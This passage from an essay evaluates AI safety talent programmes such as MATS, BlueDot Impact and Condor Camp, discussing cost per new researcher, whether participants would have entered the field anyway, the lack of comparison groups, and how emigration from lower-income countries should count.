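If half of the new entrants would have joined anyway, the cost of each additional person doubles. But only 20 of the 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career in their applications, and BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. If that is right, each additional person cost more than five times the figure obtained by dividing the total cost by 105.

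The other 85 may still have benefited by entering sooner. If each started six months earlier, the course added about 42 years of work in total, which is a lot if human research will stay useful for only a few more years. But the £7,524 figure excludes what other programmes and funders later spent on the same 20 people.

AI Safety Camp's estimated cost per new researcher is between $6,000 and $60,000. The estimate depends on whether the annual budget is $60,000 or $300,000, and whether a year's 100 participants produce five new researchers or ten.

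Condor did not report any jobs from the South African camp, so its cost per job can't be calculated. Condor gives the total cost as $61,004, or $2,542 per participant, though the items it lists add up to about $66,400. Those items don't include Condor's permanent staff, whom Open Philanthropy's grants to the Brazilian camps may have helped to pay. Two people reached later application stages, so the stated total comes to about $30,500 per promising application.

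Judging programmes by cost per placement can also lead them to select the wrong people. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) explains that the funder judged some career programmes by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for their budget. A programme can do well on that measure by choosing people who are already close to entering the field. A Cambridge graduate with two publications is cheap to place, while Dilnoza, the database manager in Tashkent, would need a mentor, part-time pay and perhaps two years. But Dilnoza is much less likely to enter the field without help. The measure works only if the funder excludes people who would have changed careers anyway.

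### Whether participants would have got in anyway

Araujo, one of Condor Camp's founders, worried that the most talented people in LMICs would find international openings regardless of local programmes. The opposing claim is that visas, money and a lack of contacts stop many of them. Both can be true of different people. An olympiad medallist in São Paulo with an Italian passport will probably find a way to London, but an equally good engineer in Lagos who can't get a J-1 visa may know nobody who could suggest an alternative.

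Most of the evidence so far is what participants believe. In a survey that 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Including "possibly" makes that figure weaker evidence. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment.

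The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters notes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that 30% of MATS alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. But the share would probably be lower among fellows from LMICs, who are less likely to have savings.

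Alumni who answered a 2025 survey most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30), giving them professional contacts (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). Trang lacks professional contacts and a mentor's reference, so the fellowship may make more difference to her than to a student in Berkeley. MATS calls the results an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer. The results are also not broken down by country.

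Following rejected applicants who were close to the cut-off would be a much better test. If Araujo is right, many of them should be in the field 18 months later. If barriers matter more, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants should be much larger among those from LMICs than among those from rich countries. The figures in this table are invented.

| In AI safety after 18 months | Just accepted | Just rejected | Difference |
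|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from rich countries | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Applicants from LMICs | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

This programme places a larger share of its participants from rich countries than of those from LMICs, but it makes three times as much difference to those from LMICs. A funder who saw only the placement rates in the first column would wrongly conclude that the programme helps participants from rich countries more. To find out which barrier matters, the programme would also need to record which passports applicants hold, how much they have in savings and whether they knew anyone in the field before applying.

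One organiser at ML4Good objected that a comparison near the cut-off leaves out the three best participants, who may achieve more than all the others combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme, which was Araujo's worry too. Programmes could get some evidence about the best applicants by looking at those who were selected but could not come. If a strong applicant missed a fellowship because a consulate refused a visa, their later work gives a rough idea of what the fellowship would have changed, although the refusal may also keep them out of later jobs.

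A programme's effect also depends on whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so many junior posts probably have several suitable candidates. Hiring a Kenyan instead of an equally able Londoner would then add little to the amount of safety research, although it would change who does it. Whether a funder counts that as a success depends on whether they want wider access or only more research, so it helps to settle the aim before looking at the numbers.

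### Who has used a comparison group

None of the 17 AI safety training programmes that Thomas-Walters examined has published results for any comparison group. The 17 include MATS, ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact and Apart Research. Only two give the response rate for the survey their results are based on, and only one gives a full cost per outcome. She estimates that programmes like these have received at least $70 million.

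ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded by publishing its own assessment with a response rate, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort. The closest study Thomas-Walters found in the wider EA movement compared people who had attended EA conferences with people who had not.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to speed up careers that might have happened anyway. He opposes choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want the best people, and because he thinks every cohort counts when advanced AI may be a few years away. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do. MATS already has their scores, and many of their later jobs are listed on LinkedIn. MATS would need their consent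 or another legal basis to use the data.

Such a comparison depends on applicants just above and just below the cutoff being similar, and they probably are. MATS found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. In BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, 20% of the participants who proved strong had received only a "neutral" rating when they applied, compared with 25% of all participants.

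Repeat applications make the comparison harder. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Someone rejected in one round may get in a year later and find a job because of MATS. An evaluator can keep such people in the rejected group, which will make the programme look less effective than it is, or compare how quickly each group found a first job.

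Small numbers are a bigger problem for programmes in LMICs. Suppose 60% of accepted applicants and 45% of rejected ones enter the field. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 18 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 300 in each group, the margin falls to 8 points. A camp with 24 participants would need to pool its data with many other camps and agree with them in advance on what counts as success.

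Some training programmes outside AI safety have measured their results against a comparison group. A Polish organisation that helps women into technology jobs had more applicants than places, so economists chose participants by lottery. Mentoring raised the chance of finding a technology job within four months by 13 percentage points. An online programme raised it by 9 points and cost about $15 per person, or roughly $167 for each additional job. The World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps* describes a randomised trial of a coding bootcamp in Medellín, Colombia. Kabakoo, a West African training organisation, compared its learners with suitable people whose entry it had delayed, and followed them for up to 32 months.

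A delayed start would suit a local AI safety group, because everyone still gets a place. If 60 suitable people in Manila applied for 30 places, the organisers could draw lots for who starts in March and who starts in September. In August they could ask everyone in both groups for their best piece of research, and have it marked by someone who doesn't know who has taken the course. Five months is too short to compare jobs, but long enough to see whether the course taught people anything they would not have learned alone.

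### Participants who move abroad

Counting every move abroad as a success ignores what happens to the people who stay. If the four students who founded the Witwatersrand group all took jobs in London, Condor could report four placements even though Johannesburg had lost its organisers. It would be just as misleading to treat every move as a loss, because emigrants can help from abroad.

Researchers can measure how emigration affects those left behind. A randomised trial of Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan students move to Germany for university, also covers the students' siblings and friends in Uganda. In the early results, Malengo reports no significant effect on the siblings' and friends' psychological wellbeing, and the researchers could rule out even moderate harm. Siblings and friends also had higher hopes for their own education and income. Measuring wellbeing can miss other losses,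 such as a student group losing its only competent teacher.

An AI safety programme could ask alumni who have moved away how many hours a month they spend helping people at home. It could also call the group at Witwatersrand to ask whether it still meets and who runs it now.
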